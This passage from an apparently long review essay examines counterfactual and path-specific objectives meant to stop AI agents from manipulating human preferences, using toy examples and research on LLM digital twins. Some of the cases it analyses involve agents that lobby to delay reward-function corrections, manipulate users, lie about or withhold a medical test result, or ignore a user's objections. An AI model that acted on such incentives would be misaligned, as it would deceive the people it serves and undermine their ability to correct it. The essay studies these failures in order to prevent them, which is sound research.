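Holtman stresses that the agent has a fully accurate model of the world, so its mistake does not come from ignorance. Holtman also sees a benefit in this "bureaucratic blindness", which keeps decisions with the people who set the policy. For example, a government agency may keep awarding solar subsidies under the current policy until the day it changes, even if its staff know that the change is coming and agree with it. This defence is convincing for subsidies, but less so for actions that will do damage after the policy changes.

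The false assumption can also be harmless. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function will stay in force and it will control all its later actions. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent has no reason to avoid the user who corrects its reward function, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. However, they see an advantage in agents with counterfactual reward functions, which can anticipate corrections and plan for several possible future reward functions. This may make them more careful about side effects.

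### The people in the planning world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the planning world, a model the agent builds from those observations and uses to choose its next action. An ordinary agent's planning world is the best forecast it can make, while a counterfactual planner's is deliberately inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and then carries it out in the learning world.

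An agent with an input terminal plans as if its current reward function will stay in force whatever anyone uploads. Its model of people can otherwise be realistic, so the people it simulates react as real people would to a terminal that doesn't work.

Holtman's earlier paper simulates what happens next. People in the planning world upload the reward function for electric cars, but the factory keeps making petrol cars. They try the terminal again without success and conclude that something has broken. After about three steps, they attack the factory and disable the equipment that makes petrol cars. In the learning world, the terminal works and the agent switches to electric cars, so people have no reason to attack.

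The imaginary attack can still change what the real agent does. When people upload a new reward function, the agent's compensation depends on what it would have earned by continuing to make petrol cars. The agent calculates this amount in a simulated future that includes the attack. The simulated attack comes only after the upload, so the agent can gain by delaying the real upload. It does this by building nine cars instead of ten in a step and spending the remaining resources on lobbying.

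Whether the agent lobbies depends on how effective lobbying is. When Holtman varied how far one lobbying action delays the upload, the agent lobbied at every tested value from 0.4 to 0.8 steps, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above. Very effective lobbying probably makes early lobbying unnecessary, because the simulated agent can hold off the attack after the upload instead. Holtman finds this encouraging, since it suggests that the safeguard works better for more powerful agents. But the result comes from one toy world with one kind of manipulation, and the same simulation shows that a false prediction can bring back the behaviour the design was supposed to remove.

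### Agents that assume they cannot affect anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online forum post, proposes a decision theory, which is a rule for choosing actions based on beliefs about them. An agent following this rule assumes that its action has no effect on any other agent's decisions or on its own later decisions.

The agent starts with a causal graph of its situation. On every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, it cuts the last arrow. To model what the other agent is responding to, it then uses a fixed estimate of how likely it is to take each of its own possible actions. In the fish example, the household counts as another agent because it decides how much to eat. If the assistant puts the chance that it suggests fish recipes at 50%, it plans as if five and eight portions were equally likely, even in a week when it has just decided to suggest the recipes.

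LCDT is meant to rule out deception, which works by changing what somebody else decides. In one test problem, an agent earns points for matching a human's choice over several rounds. If it deliberately fails every early round, the human will copy its choice in the last round, which is worth more. An agent that traces all the effects of its actions does this, but an LCDT agent assumes that its early choices cannot affect the human's last one, so it tries to match every time.

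The post acknowledges that such an agent cannot even ask a human to open a door, since it expects the request to change nothing. As in the fish example, better knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because the agent cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision, and the model it learns from experience can remain accurate.

A commenter on the post argues that the assumption leads to contradictions. An agent might be able to burn a kite that someone is flying, and put the chance that it will do so at 10%. After deciding to burn the kite, it must still assume a 90% chance that the person can steer it. The commenter adds that almost any action with consequences changes what other people can do, so the agent must believe either that it affects nothing or that people will go on using things that no longer exist.

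Another participant accepts the contradiction but argues that the agent's main use is to simulate other reasoners, which does not require it to influence anyone, and that the inconsistency never affects what it learns. Holtman, who also joined the discussion, points out that the calculation would still produce an answer, with the agent predicting a person miming flying a kite. The danger is that a strange prediction leads to a strange action. The first commenter suggests that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later self will act the same way whatever it does now.

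These examples suggest that some false assumptions are safer than others. A household could try new recipes and keep its old appetite, though this would be unusual. But nobody can steer a kite that has burned, so a model trained on real situations has little basis for predicting what would happen if somebody did.

### Whether frequent replanning keeps the error small

An agent can avoid relying on a false forecast for long by observing the world again and replanning before every decision. Farquhar and colleagues build this into their method by restarting the baseline from the current state each time. In one version of the ice-cream example, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes cleared the short route by accident and then used it. It averaged 1.43 points, compared with 1 point for always taking the long route.

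Their recommender simulation barely tests what happens when a system must act on a false prediction. Each recommender went on learning from users' actual clicks, and the counterfactual preferences affected only the score used to decide, every ten steps, which recommenders to copy and which to discard. It is therefore not very reassuring that the path-specific versions were about as accurate as the ordinary one.

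The fish example shows what replanning can achieve. Suppose the recipes raise the household's appetite by a quarter of a portion a week, from five portions at the start to eight in week 12.

| How the assistant plans | Portions short in week 12 | Total portions short over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the appetite and orders every week, with the baseline reset each time | 0.25 | 3 |
| Orders every week, with the baseline set once at the start | 3 | 19.5 |
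| Signs a 12-week contract at the start | 3 | 19.5 |

Weekly replanning removes about 85% of the shortfall. It can't remove the rest because each new plan assumes that the recipes will have no further effect from that day on. As a result, the assistant is always a week behind, and its errors are always in the same direction.

Replanning does not help if the baseline is set only once. The assistant can see that the household now wants eight portions, but its objective still requires it to plan for people who never saw the recipes. Farquhar and colleagues identify a similar weakness in an earlier method that regularly moves recommenders between separate groups of users. They say the method works poorly over many steps because the groups drift apart and never return to a shared starting point. Resetting the baseline avoids this problem but changes the agent's target each time.

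The reply also works only if preferences change gradually and visibly. If the household's appetite jumps from five portions to eight within a week, the assistant will be three portions short that week, however carefully it replans afterwards. Many preferences are also hard to measure, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge for psychological states such as beliefs. Acting on the false forecast can hide the evidence against it. A household that receives five portions will eat five, whether it wanted five or eight. Unless the assistant learns about the extra trips to the shop, its records will appear to confirm the forecast.

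Replanning is least useful when an action cannot be undone. Holtman's agent makes a new plan at every step, with perfect information about the current state of the factory, and still builds equipment it will never use. In another version of the simulation, the machines for making electric cars will break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops to maintain them at step 3. At step 3, the agent is planning for a future in which it makes only petrol cars, so it skips the maintenance. When the new reward function arrives after step 6, the agent immediately switches to electric cars. It makes them for three steps until the machines break, and the factory produces nothing more.

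## Counterfactual preferences that data cannot reveal

The assistant that ordered too little fish had the correct figure for how much the household would have eaten without its recipes. Designers rarely have this kind of information about real people, and sometimes no amount of data can provide it.

### Swords and maces

Armstrong and Gorman take their example from mobile games. A matchmaking program picks an opponent for each new player and earns whatever the player then spends on weapons. It can earn more by choosing a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys one.

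To remove this incentive, designers could score each match by what the player would have bought with their original ranking of the weapons, everything else being equal. This works if the choice is between two equally good swords, one flashy and expensive. The player learns the same swordsmanship from either opponent, so only the ranking depends on the program's choice. Under the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword, so the program gains nothing by showing off the flashy one.

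In this version of the example, a mace that is just as good replaces the flashy sword. The sword costs 10 and the mace costs 30. A mace handles differently, so a player who loses to one starts to overrate maces and also starts learning to fight with one.

| What the player is learning to use | How the player ranks the weapons | Does it happen? | Spending if ranking decides | Spending if skill decides |
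|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Equal (original ranking) | Yes, after facing a sword | 10 | 10 |
| Mace | Mace is better | Yes, after facing a mace | 30 | 30 |
| Mace | Equal (original ranking) | Never | 10 | 30 |
| Sword | Mace is better | Never | 30 | 10 |

To score a match against a mace, the program needs the third row, which is a player who has mace skills and the original ranking. It could arrange a million matches without including such a player. Its data fit two models equally well. In one, players buy the weapon they rank higher, or the cheaper one if they rank both equally. In the other, players buy the weapon they are learning to use.

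If the program learns that ranking decides, both matches score 10, so it might still choose the mace. If it learns that skill decides, the mace match scores 30, and the program manipulates new players as before. Armstrong and Gorman note that counterfactual objectives often allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

The gap also shows up in their formula. Let $\pi$ be the program's choice of opponent, $R_0$ and $R$ the player's ranking before and after the match, $U$ the actual spending and $U_c$ the counterfactual spending. The program computes

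$$P(U_c = u \mid \pi = p, R_0 = r_0) := P(U = u \mid \pi = p, R = r_0).$$

It can estimate the right-hand side from experience only if some players still have ranking $r_0$ after match $p$. After a match against a mace, none do, so it cannot estimate that value from the data.

Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to mutual information, which two variables have when knowing one helps predict the other. In the mace example, ranking and skill predict each other perfectly. In real games the link would be looser, and a few players would end up in the third row. With enough data, the program could estimate their spending, but these players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. If 10 players in 10,000 are like this, the program will base its treatment of everyone on those 10.

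In the comments, Everitt agreed that side effects on a variable remain possible, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

The right description depends on how players actually behave. If skill determines what they buy, the mace match earns more because of what it teaches, and the distorted ranking is a side effect. But if ranking determines what they buy and the program has wrongly learned that skill does, all its extra income comes from distorted rankings. The graphical test would still show no control incentive, because its result depends on the graph behind the objective, not on the accuracy of the program's predictions.

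Holtman, also in the comments, suggests holding the player's knowledge at its original value too. The program then needs to know only what players buy with their original skills and ranking, which it can observe. But if opponents affect spending only through ranking and skill, every opponent now scores the same. Holtman concedes that holding more variables fixed gradually removes the program's ability to choose profitable matches, and that picking opponents at random would be simpler.

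### When one variable needs two values

A more general obstacle remains even if researchers can run any experiment. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments can determine an effect that travels along chosen causal paths. Its example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all directly affect the patient's survival, but headaches do not.

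Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by determining which antibiotics patients take. The direct path requires the pneumonia status a patient has with AZT, while the antibiotic path requires the status the same patient would have had without it, and no patient has both at once. Avin and colleagues call a variable that must take different values along different paths a recanting witness.

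The same question about painkillers has an answer. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they need only the value they have without AZT. Researchers can measure how common headaches are without the drug, measure survival with the drug at each level of headache, and combine the results:

$$\sum_h P(\text{survival} \mid do(\text{AZT}, h)\,)\; P(h \mid do(\text{no AZT})\,).$$

In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the action affects along a kept path, and that affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut one. Avin and colleagues prove that if there is one, no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments are enough, provided that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. (Farquhar and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, but draw the right conclusion from it.)

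Path-specific objectives for recommenders usually have such a witness. Suppose the posts a recommender shows affect whether a reader follows a political forum. Following the forum puts more links in front of the reader, and the objective keeps this path to clicks. Following it also makes the reader more interested in politics, and the designers have cut that path because preferences are delicate. The objective therefore requires knowing whether each reader would follow the forum after seeing the recommender's posts and whether the same reader would follow it after seeing the default posts. Farquhar and colleagues find the same structure whenever their method looks more than one step ahead.

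The proof by Avin and colleagues uses two small models that fit the forum example. Readers fall into three groups of equal size. Experiments show that two thirds of readers follow the forum after the default posts and one third after the new posts. Readers who follow the forum or like politics always click, and the rest click half the time.

| Group | If everyone switches: follows after default posts / new posts | If some only leave: follows after default posts / new posts |
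|---|---|---|
| A | No / yes | Yes / yes |
| B | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| C | Yes / no | No / no |

Both columns fit the results of every possible experiment. In both, 83% of readers click after the default posts and 67% after the new ones. But the objective scores the new posts by combining forum links from the new world with tastes from the default world. If everyone switches, each reader has either the links or the taste, so the new posts score 100%, compared with 83% for the default posts. If some readers only leave, group C has neither, and the new posts score 1 − ⅓ × ½ ≈ 83%, the same as the default posts.

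This obstacle differs from the one in the game, because Avin and colleagues assume that experimenters can set each variable separately, and nobody can do that with a player's ranking and skill. The two obstacles combine if learning to use a mace makes players rate maces more highly, because skill then becomes a recanting witness.

### What assumptions and simulators add

Extra assumptions can make up for what the data cannot reveal. Avin and colleagues note that if effects are linear, experiments may determine the answer even with a recanting witness, because each path then contributes separately to the total. In the forum example, the effects on clicks are not linear, since a taste for politics makes no difference to readers who already follow the forum.

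Farquhar and colleagues mention independence between counterfactuals as another possible assumption. In the forum example, this could mean that whether a reader follows the forum in one world doesn't predict whether they follow it in the other. Then ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/9 of readers would follow it in neither world, and the new posts would score about 89%. But people who like politics in one world probably like it in the other, so the assumption is doubtful.

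A more cautious designer could calculate bounds on the score. The share of readers who follow the forum in neither world must be between 0 and ⅓, so the score is between 83% and 100%. Here the bounds are useful because they show that the new posts score at least as well as the default ones.

Some researchers avoid the missing quantity. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces questions that mix two worlds with questions that future randomised trials could answer. For example, game designers might teach some players to use a mace in a practice mode where nobody loses to one, then see what they buy. But according to the paper, the two kinds of question no longer match closely when there is a recanting witness.

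In a simulator, a programmer can copy a reader, show the copies different posts with the same random events, and record both results. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this method in their recommender experiment. It shows how a simulated reader would have responded to a different post, but real readers may respond differently.

### Choosing the graph and measuring preferences

All of these methods start from a causal graph, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. In the game, for example, a graph with no separate variable for skill doesn't show that the designers' "everything else being equal" is ambiguous. A missing arrow into preferences can also leave open a path that the designers meant to cut.

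An early test of language models as a source of causal knowledge had discouraging results. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked models to identify confounders, which are common causes that can distort an estimated effect, in a well-known trial of heart drugs. The models were only slightly more likely to pick variables that experts considered confounders than other variables, and their answers changed with the order of the multiple-choice options. Current models may do better, but the test was easy because the models' training data included text about the experts' answers.

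Designers also have to measure the original preferences. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that a site would struggle to infer one reader's original opinions from that reader's clicks alone. It could pool clicks from many similar readers, but most of them would already have seen its posts, which makes it hard to tell original opinions from influenced ones. Carey and colleagues suggested learning from readers who had each seen only one post. The commenter agrees that this could work, but it would discard most of the data and might make recommendations much worse.

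### How well language models simulate particular people

A designer might instead ask a language model to play the reader who never saw the posts. Researchers have recently tested how well such "digital twins" match the people they imitate.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means every answer matches exactly, the twins scored 0.748, only slightly more than the 0.746 scored by a model given only demographic facts. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone.

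Better models and richer data help. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 US adults from two-hour interviews and surveys. The latest version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reports these results on questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Method | Answers that match the person's own |
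|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Roughly two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency has closed. But the rich data did not improve predictions of how people would behave in economic games played for real money. This exception is worrying for recommenders, which deal more with what people do than with what they say about themselves. Good average accuracy can also hide poor insight into individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting people's personality scores often had low average errors simply because they stayed close to typical values.

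These tests cover fixed opinions, but a baseline policy requires predicting how opinions change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person. When given the person's real starting view, five of the models showed no systematic bias, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.82 on a five-point scale. When the models had to infer the starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed.

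This favours designers who record people's preferences before the system starts, but is less encouraging for long simulations, where each predicted opinion becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Pohl and colleagues warn that such simulations may drift from the conditions in which the models are reliable. The models' views also changed more often than people's did, though by smaller amounts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) likewise found that models shown other people's opinions are more easily swayed than humans. A simulated reader may therefore change in response to a baseline that would not have changed the real reader.

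Simulations of people can also fail to keep everything else equal. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a small OpenAI model whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 different prices. Raising only the price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what competing products cost. As a result, simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, while purchases by about 1,000 real people only fell. The same could happen if a designer changed only the posts in a prompt, since the model might infer that a different sort of person was reading them. Every model Gui and Toubia tested gave better results when told how the experiment worked.

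### Why accurate predictions do not validate counterfactual ones

Even a twin that predicted every actual answer could be wrong about what its human would have answered in other circumstances. Both models of the game predict all actual purchases, after all. Laudy (2026) explains in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* that checking a simulator against what people actually did supports its counterfactual predictions only if it is about as accurate in the conditions they did not experience. Similar accuracy is more plausible for two doses of a drug than for a drug and an operation. By the same reasoning, it is more plausible for two similar selections of news than for a year with the recommender and a year without it.

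Comparing a simulator with randomised trials can reveal errors in average effects, but not in how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Laudy describes two simulators of a treatment that raises the average outcome from 5 to 6. In one, people who would do well with the treatment would mostly do well without it too, and 87% benefit. In the other, people who would do well with it tend to do badly without it, and 61% benefit while 39% are harmed. Both simulators pass every test against observable data. Language models add a practical difficulty, because asking them about the two conditions separately produces two unrelated random draws. Laudy lists ways to link the answers, such as asking for both in one prompt, but stresses that these methods impose a link without showing that it is correct. As of April 2026, no simulator based on a language model had passed Laudy's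 full set of tests for any specific causal question.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise the common practice of checking a model against people in one setting and then trusting it in another where no human data exist. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Hullman and colleagues prefer to collect some human answers to the question at hand and use them to correct the bias in a larger set of simulated answers.

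A site could estimate average counterfactual preferences by showing inert posts to a randomly chosen group of readers for a year and then measuring their preferences, using simulations to make the estimate more precise. This would supply the distribution of preferences that Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts reward requires, as long as the site can measure preferences at all. But a path-specific objective that looks several steps ahead usually also depends on how the same reader would have turned out both with and without the inert posts, and there are no human answers to check those estimates against.

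## Ignoring real changes in what people want

People change their minds for good reasons, and a counterfactual preference objective can require an agent to disregard the change. This would be a problem even for a site that could estimate counterfactual preferences perfectly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore an actual correction from its user if the user would not have made that correction under the baseline policy.

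A small addition to the grid of rocks and diamonds shows how an agent can ignore a real change in what the user wants. Under the baseline policy, the agent walks to the user, who corrects the reward function to favour diamonds, and then stays there. Suppose the real agent instead starts delivering diamonds. When the first one arrives, the user realises that it belongs to a neighbour and changes the reward function to penalise diamonds. Under the baseline policy no diamond arrives, so the user never makes this second correction. The agent follows the reward function the user would have chosen under that policy, so it keeps collecting diamonds even if it knows that the user objects. Corrections like this are probably common, because people often discover what they don't want by watching a system do it.

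Everitt and colleagues describe a similar failure in agents that treat the user's true wishes as a hidden fact and infer them from what the user says. Such an agent may wrongly judge a correction to be uninformative. A better model of the user would fix that mistake but would not help the counterfactual agent, which has made no mistake about the user.

### A patient who hears a test result

In a hypothetical medical case, an assistant arranges 12 weeks of exercise for a patient who wants to run a marathon. Before the first week, it passes on an accurate test result showing that the patient has a heart condition that makes hard running dangerous. The patient now wants gentle walks instead. If the assistant had done nothing, the patient would have learned the result from a letter four weeks later.

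Suppose the patient values a week of marathon training at 10 points before the news and −5 after it, and a week of walks at 2 points before and 8 after.

| Preferences the assistant serves | Weeks of training | Weeks of walks | Value to the actual patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the news | 12 | 0 | −60 |
| Simulated baseline of doing nothing | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| Actual preferences | 0 | 12 | 96 |

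With frozen preferences, the assistant gives itself 120 points for a plan that the patient rates at −60. With the simulated baseline, it switches to walks only when the letter would have arrived. In both cases, it is right about what the uninformed patient would have wanted.

Arguably, the patient's preferences never changed, because the patient always wanted to stay healthy and has only learned a new fact. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, and they mention scoring events as the person would with correct beliefs as an option. But they point out that current methods of learning a reward function from people's feedback mix preferences with beliefs, moods and cravings, and they expect separating them to be very hard. An assistant that has learned only "wants marathon training" has no record of what the patient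 would want with a weak heart. The argument also doesn't cover changes that go beyond belief, such as coming to love opera after hearing a lot of it.

### Which changes each baseline follows

People's preferences can change because of the outside world, the agent or both, and the change can be legitimate or illegitimate. Changes that come from information or teaching, or that the person asked for, usually seem legitimate, while changes caused by deception or pressure do not. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes a duty for AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor to prevent legitimate ones.

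Whether an AI system caused a change in what people want does not settle whether the change is legitimate. An assistant can change what people want by informing them honestly, and a fraudster can do so by deceiving them without using AI. The table shows whether an agent's target follows each change under three baselines.

| Change | Cause | Legitimate? | Frozen at the start | Simulated baseline set once | Baseline reset at each step |
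|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader wants war news after a war breaks out | Outside world | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster persuades a saver to want a worthless investment | Outside world | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patient wants walks after the assistant passes on a test result | Agent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Agent | No | No | No | Yes |
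| A program suggests a Latin class, and the teacher makes the student love Latin | Both | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of the baselines separates legitimate changes in preferences from illegitimate ones. Frozen preferences leave out every change. The simulated baseline leaves out any change that would not have happened without the agent, so it would include the student's love of Latin only if the student would have found the class anyway. A baseline reset at each step starts from people's current preferences, so it also includes the effects of past manipulation, which can build up over time.

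*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system with a snapshot of someone's preferences risks misrepresenting their longer-term commitments. It adds that designers who judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences cannot tell whether it respects people or shapes what they want.

A recorded change may also be random variation rather than a real change in what someone wants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements vary over time, sometimes because they have thought further and sometimes at random. It suggests reweighting people's answers when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the variation is random. Choosing between these methods requires knowing how the preferences changed. A simulated baseline shows whether the agent affected the preferences, but not whether it did so by giving reasons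 or by applying pressure.

### Pulling people back

An agent that ignores a change may also undo it. This can happen in Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example if the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Each further exposure keeps him one, but if the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his original views.

| Preferences used for scoring | Exposing Bob | Doing nothing |
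|---|---|---|
| Bob's original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's views as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

If the designers freeze Bob's preferences at this first meeting, ten exposures earn 1,000 points and ten steps of doing nothing earn −1,000. Suppose Bob happens to drop his conspiracy theories at step five. He would rate the next exposure at −100, but the agent still counts it as 100, so it exposes him again and he returns to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They add that collecting Bob's preferences again from time to time may not help, because once he is locked in, he will ask for more exposure.

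A simulated baseline does better in this case. Without the system, Bob would have dropped his theories after one step, so under the natural-shifts objective the system exposes him once, for 100 points, and then leaves him alone. This works only because Bob would have recovered without the system. If he would have stayed a conspiracy theorist without it, but changed his mind because it happened to show him a good rebuttal, the natural-shifts objective would also lead the system to pull him back toward his theories.

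In this example, the agent earns 100 points for the exposure whatever Bob believes afterwards, so his return to conspiracy theories is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues still count lock-in as an incentive for influence, because their definition is broader and resembles Carey's impact incentive.

The agent can also have a control incentive to reverse a change in people's preferences if those preferences affect what they do. Suppose an assistant earns points for the patient's exercise sessions only when the patient turns up. Its counterfactual reward function was frozen before the news, and it correctly predicts that the informed patient will skip marathon training. It can earn 2 points a week by arranging walks, or 10 by convincing the patient that the test was wrong, so that the patient resumes marathon training. If it had planned further ahead, it would have had a reason to withhold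 the result.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where a robot and a human make soup together. The human at first enjoys only delivering finished plates, but doing a task makes them enjoy it more. After putting one onion in a pot, they would enjoy both tasks equally and want to spend more time on onions. That would lower the robot's score, which depends on the human's initial preference for delivering plates. The robot therefore has a reason to block the human from reaching the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the game's score.

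A path-specific objective avoids this incentive. The assistant expects the patient to come to training whatever it says about the test, so it gains nothing by lying. But because of that same expectation, it keeps booking sessions that nobody attends.

An agent can even cause a change and then ignore it. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though the life would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to try. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and loses 10 points per step under his new preferences. Under his initial preferences, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would never have tried poetry and would still dream of it. The baseline therefore leaves out the experience that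 taught him the life did not suit him.

### Different cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues argue that it may be impossible for a formula to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones if it uses only states, actions and rewards. They compare Bob with Diana, who is lying tired on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

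Diana's example has the same numbers and structure as Bob's. Suppose the right policy is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Any formula that uses only the numbers must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Under the natural-shifts objective, the best policy is to leave both alone.

The argument depends partly on the model leaving out relevant details. A fuller model could record that the trainer was honest and the conspiracy content was not. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant details in practice. They also admit that nudging Diana might be paternalistic.

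Sometimes the person has asked the assistant to ignore a later change. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. She could use the same words whether she is giving in to a craving or has reconsidered how she wants to live, but the assistant should probably keep to the original instruction in the first case and follow the new one in the second.

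### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers had already found a similar fault in their own theories, many of which explain what a thing is like by what would happen in hypothetical circumstances. For example, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* describes how such theories can fail because putting the thing in those circumstances may change it. A shy chameleon sitting unobserved on a leaf is green, but it turns red whenever people look at it. It would look red to observers, so the theory wrongly implies that it is red now.

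Suikkanen credits Robert Shope with discovering this "conditional fallacy" in 1978. Shope's *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* criticises the two philosophers' definitions of rational desires, mainly because they rely on claims about what would happen if something were the case.

Theories of what is good for people have the same weakness. On one theory, an act is good if a fully rational and informed person would want to do it. A squash player who loses his temper after defeats would want to shake his opponent's hand if he were fully rational, but the actual player would hit her if he tried. Imagining him as fully rational removes his temper, which is the reason he should stay away.

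Under a counterfactual preference objective, the agent should similarly bring about what the person would want if the agent had followed the baseline policy. Designers choose the baseline to remove manipulation, but in the medical case it also removes the test result, which is the reason the patient should not run.

The baseline can also remove the user's reason to form a preference. For example, a user whose agent stands still has no reason to correct how it collects diamonds. Suikkanen makes a similar objection to the philosopher Nicholas Southwood, who holds that an act is wrong if people who reasoned together perfectly would agree on a code forbidding it. Suikkanen argues that such people would never settle disagreements by force, so they would have no reason to forbid it.

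The comparison has limits. Southwood's theory is an account of what makes acts wrong, so a single counterexample is a serious problem for it. Everitt and colleagues claim only that the baseline may be a good indication of what a non-manipulated user wants, and an indication can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. But the baseline's errors are predictable, since it is least reliable about preferences people form in response to what the agent does.

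Some of the philosophers' repairs carry over to AI systems better than others. Crispin Wright restricts such definitions to cases where the hypothetical circumstances actually hold. For an AI system, this would mean trusting the baseline preferences only if the agent had followed the baseline, so an agent that did anything else would have no target. Michael Smith instead separates the person who judges from the situation they judge. The squash player's fully rational self considers what his actual, hot-tempered self should do, and advises against the handshake.

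Designers could use Smith's idea by asking the patient in advance what the assistant should do if a test reveals a heart condition. The patient would presumably choose walks. The original Bob, asked what the system should show him if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, would still reject conspiracy content. Asking in advance therefore distinguishes these two changes, both caused by the agent, which no baseline in the table does. It works less well for Diana, who rejects nudges while tired, and for Derek, who cannot know what he will think of a poet's life. Designers can rely on these answers only when people can foresee a change well enough to judge it.

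Even ideal advice can go wrong. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, discusses Peter Railton's proposal that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want. A person's strongest desire might be to die if they ever become less intelligent than they were before. Their ideal version shares this desire, so when it imagines living with the actual person's abilities, it sees a terrible decline and wants to die, even though the actual person has not declined.

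The post offers two solutions. The desire could keep referring to the actual person's level of intelligence, or the ideal version could suppose that they have always been the actual person. The meaning of a preference about an AI system can shift in the same way. For example, "more variety than I get now" means one thing to a reader using a news program and another to the same reader in a baseline world of inert posts.

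### The price of not rewarding manipulation

Supporters of counterfactual objectives can accept that these objectives ignore some real changes in what people want, as a tradeoff for not rewarding manipulation. The graphical test supports them, because designers cannot cut the path that manipulation takes through people's preferences without also cutting it for honest teaching. For example, an assistant that may gain from a patient's informed change of mind may also gain from a misinformed one.

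This defence does not justify everything the baselines ignore. If a war breaks out and a reader becomes interested in it, frozen preferences ignore that interest. The program did not cause the war, so ignoring the interest does not remove any incentive to manipulate the reader. The main benefits of freezing preferences are that it is simple and that it also ignores changes caused by outside manipulators.

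Designers can reduce the loss from ignoring real changes in preferences by including legitimate influence in the baseline. In the medical case, the baseline could be to pass on every test result and otherwise do nothing. The target is then the informed patient's preferences, so the assistant arranges 12 weeks of walks, worth 96 points. The assistant still cannot change this target by manipulating the patient.

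However, the assistant's behavior depends on how it uses the target. Suppose it loses 1 point for the time it takes to pass on the result. Under a path-specific objective, it plans as if the patient already knew, so it expects to lose a point and gain nothing by telling them. It says nothing and arranges walks for someone who still expects to run a marathon. Under a counterfactual reward function, it foresees that an uninformed patient will skip the walks, so it has a reason to tell the truth. But it also has a reason to exaggerate the danger if that would improve attendance.

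Designers must also decide in advance which influences to include. This is feasible for test results but much harder for a social media feed. Carroll and colleagues note that whatever a feed shows will influence people, for example in their hobbies, travel plans or politics. Even true information is not always safe to include. In the comments on the post about Railton, its author imagines people with minds so odd that learning every fact about snails would give them a basic desire to count blades of grass.

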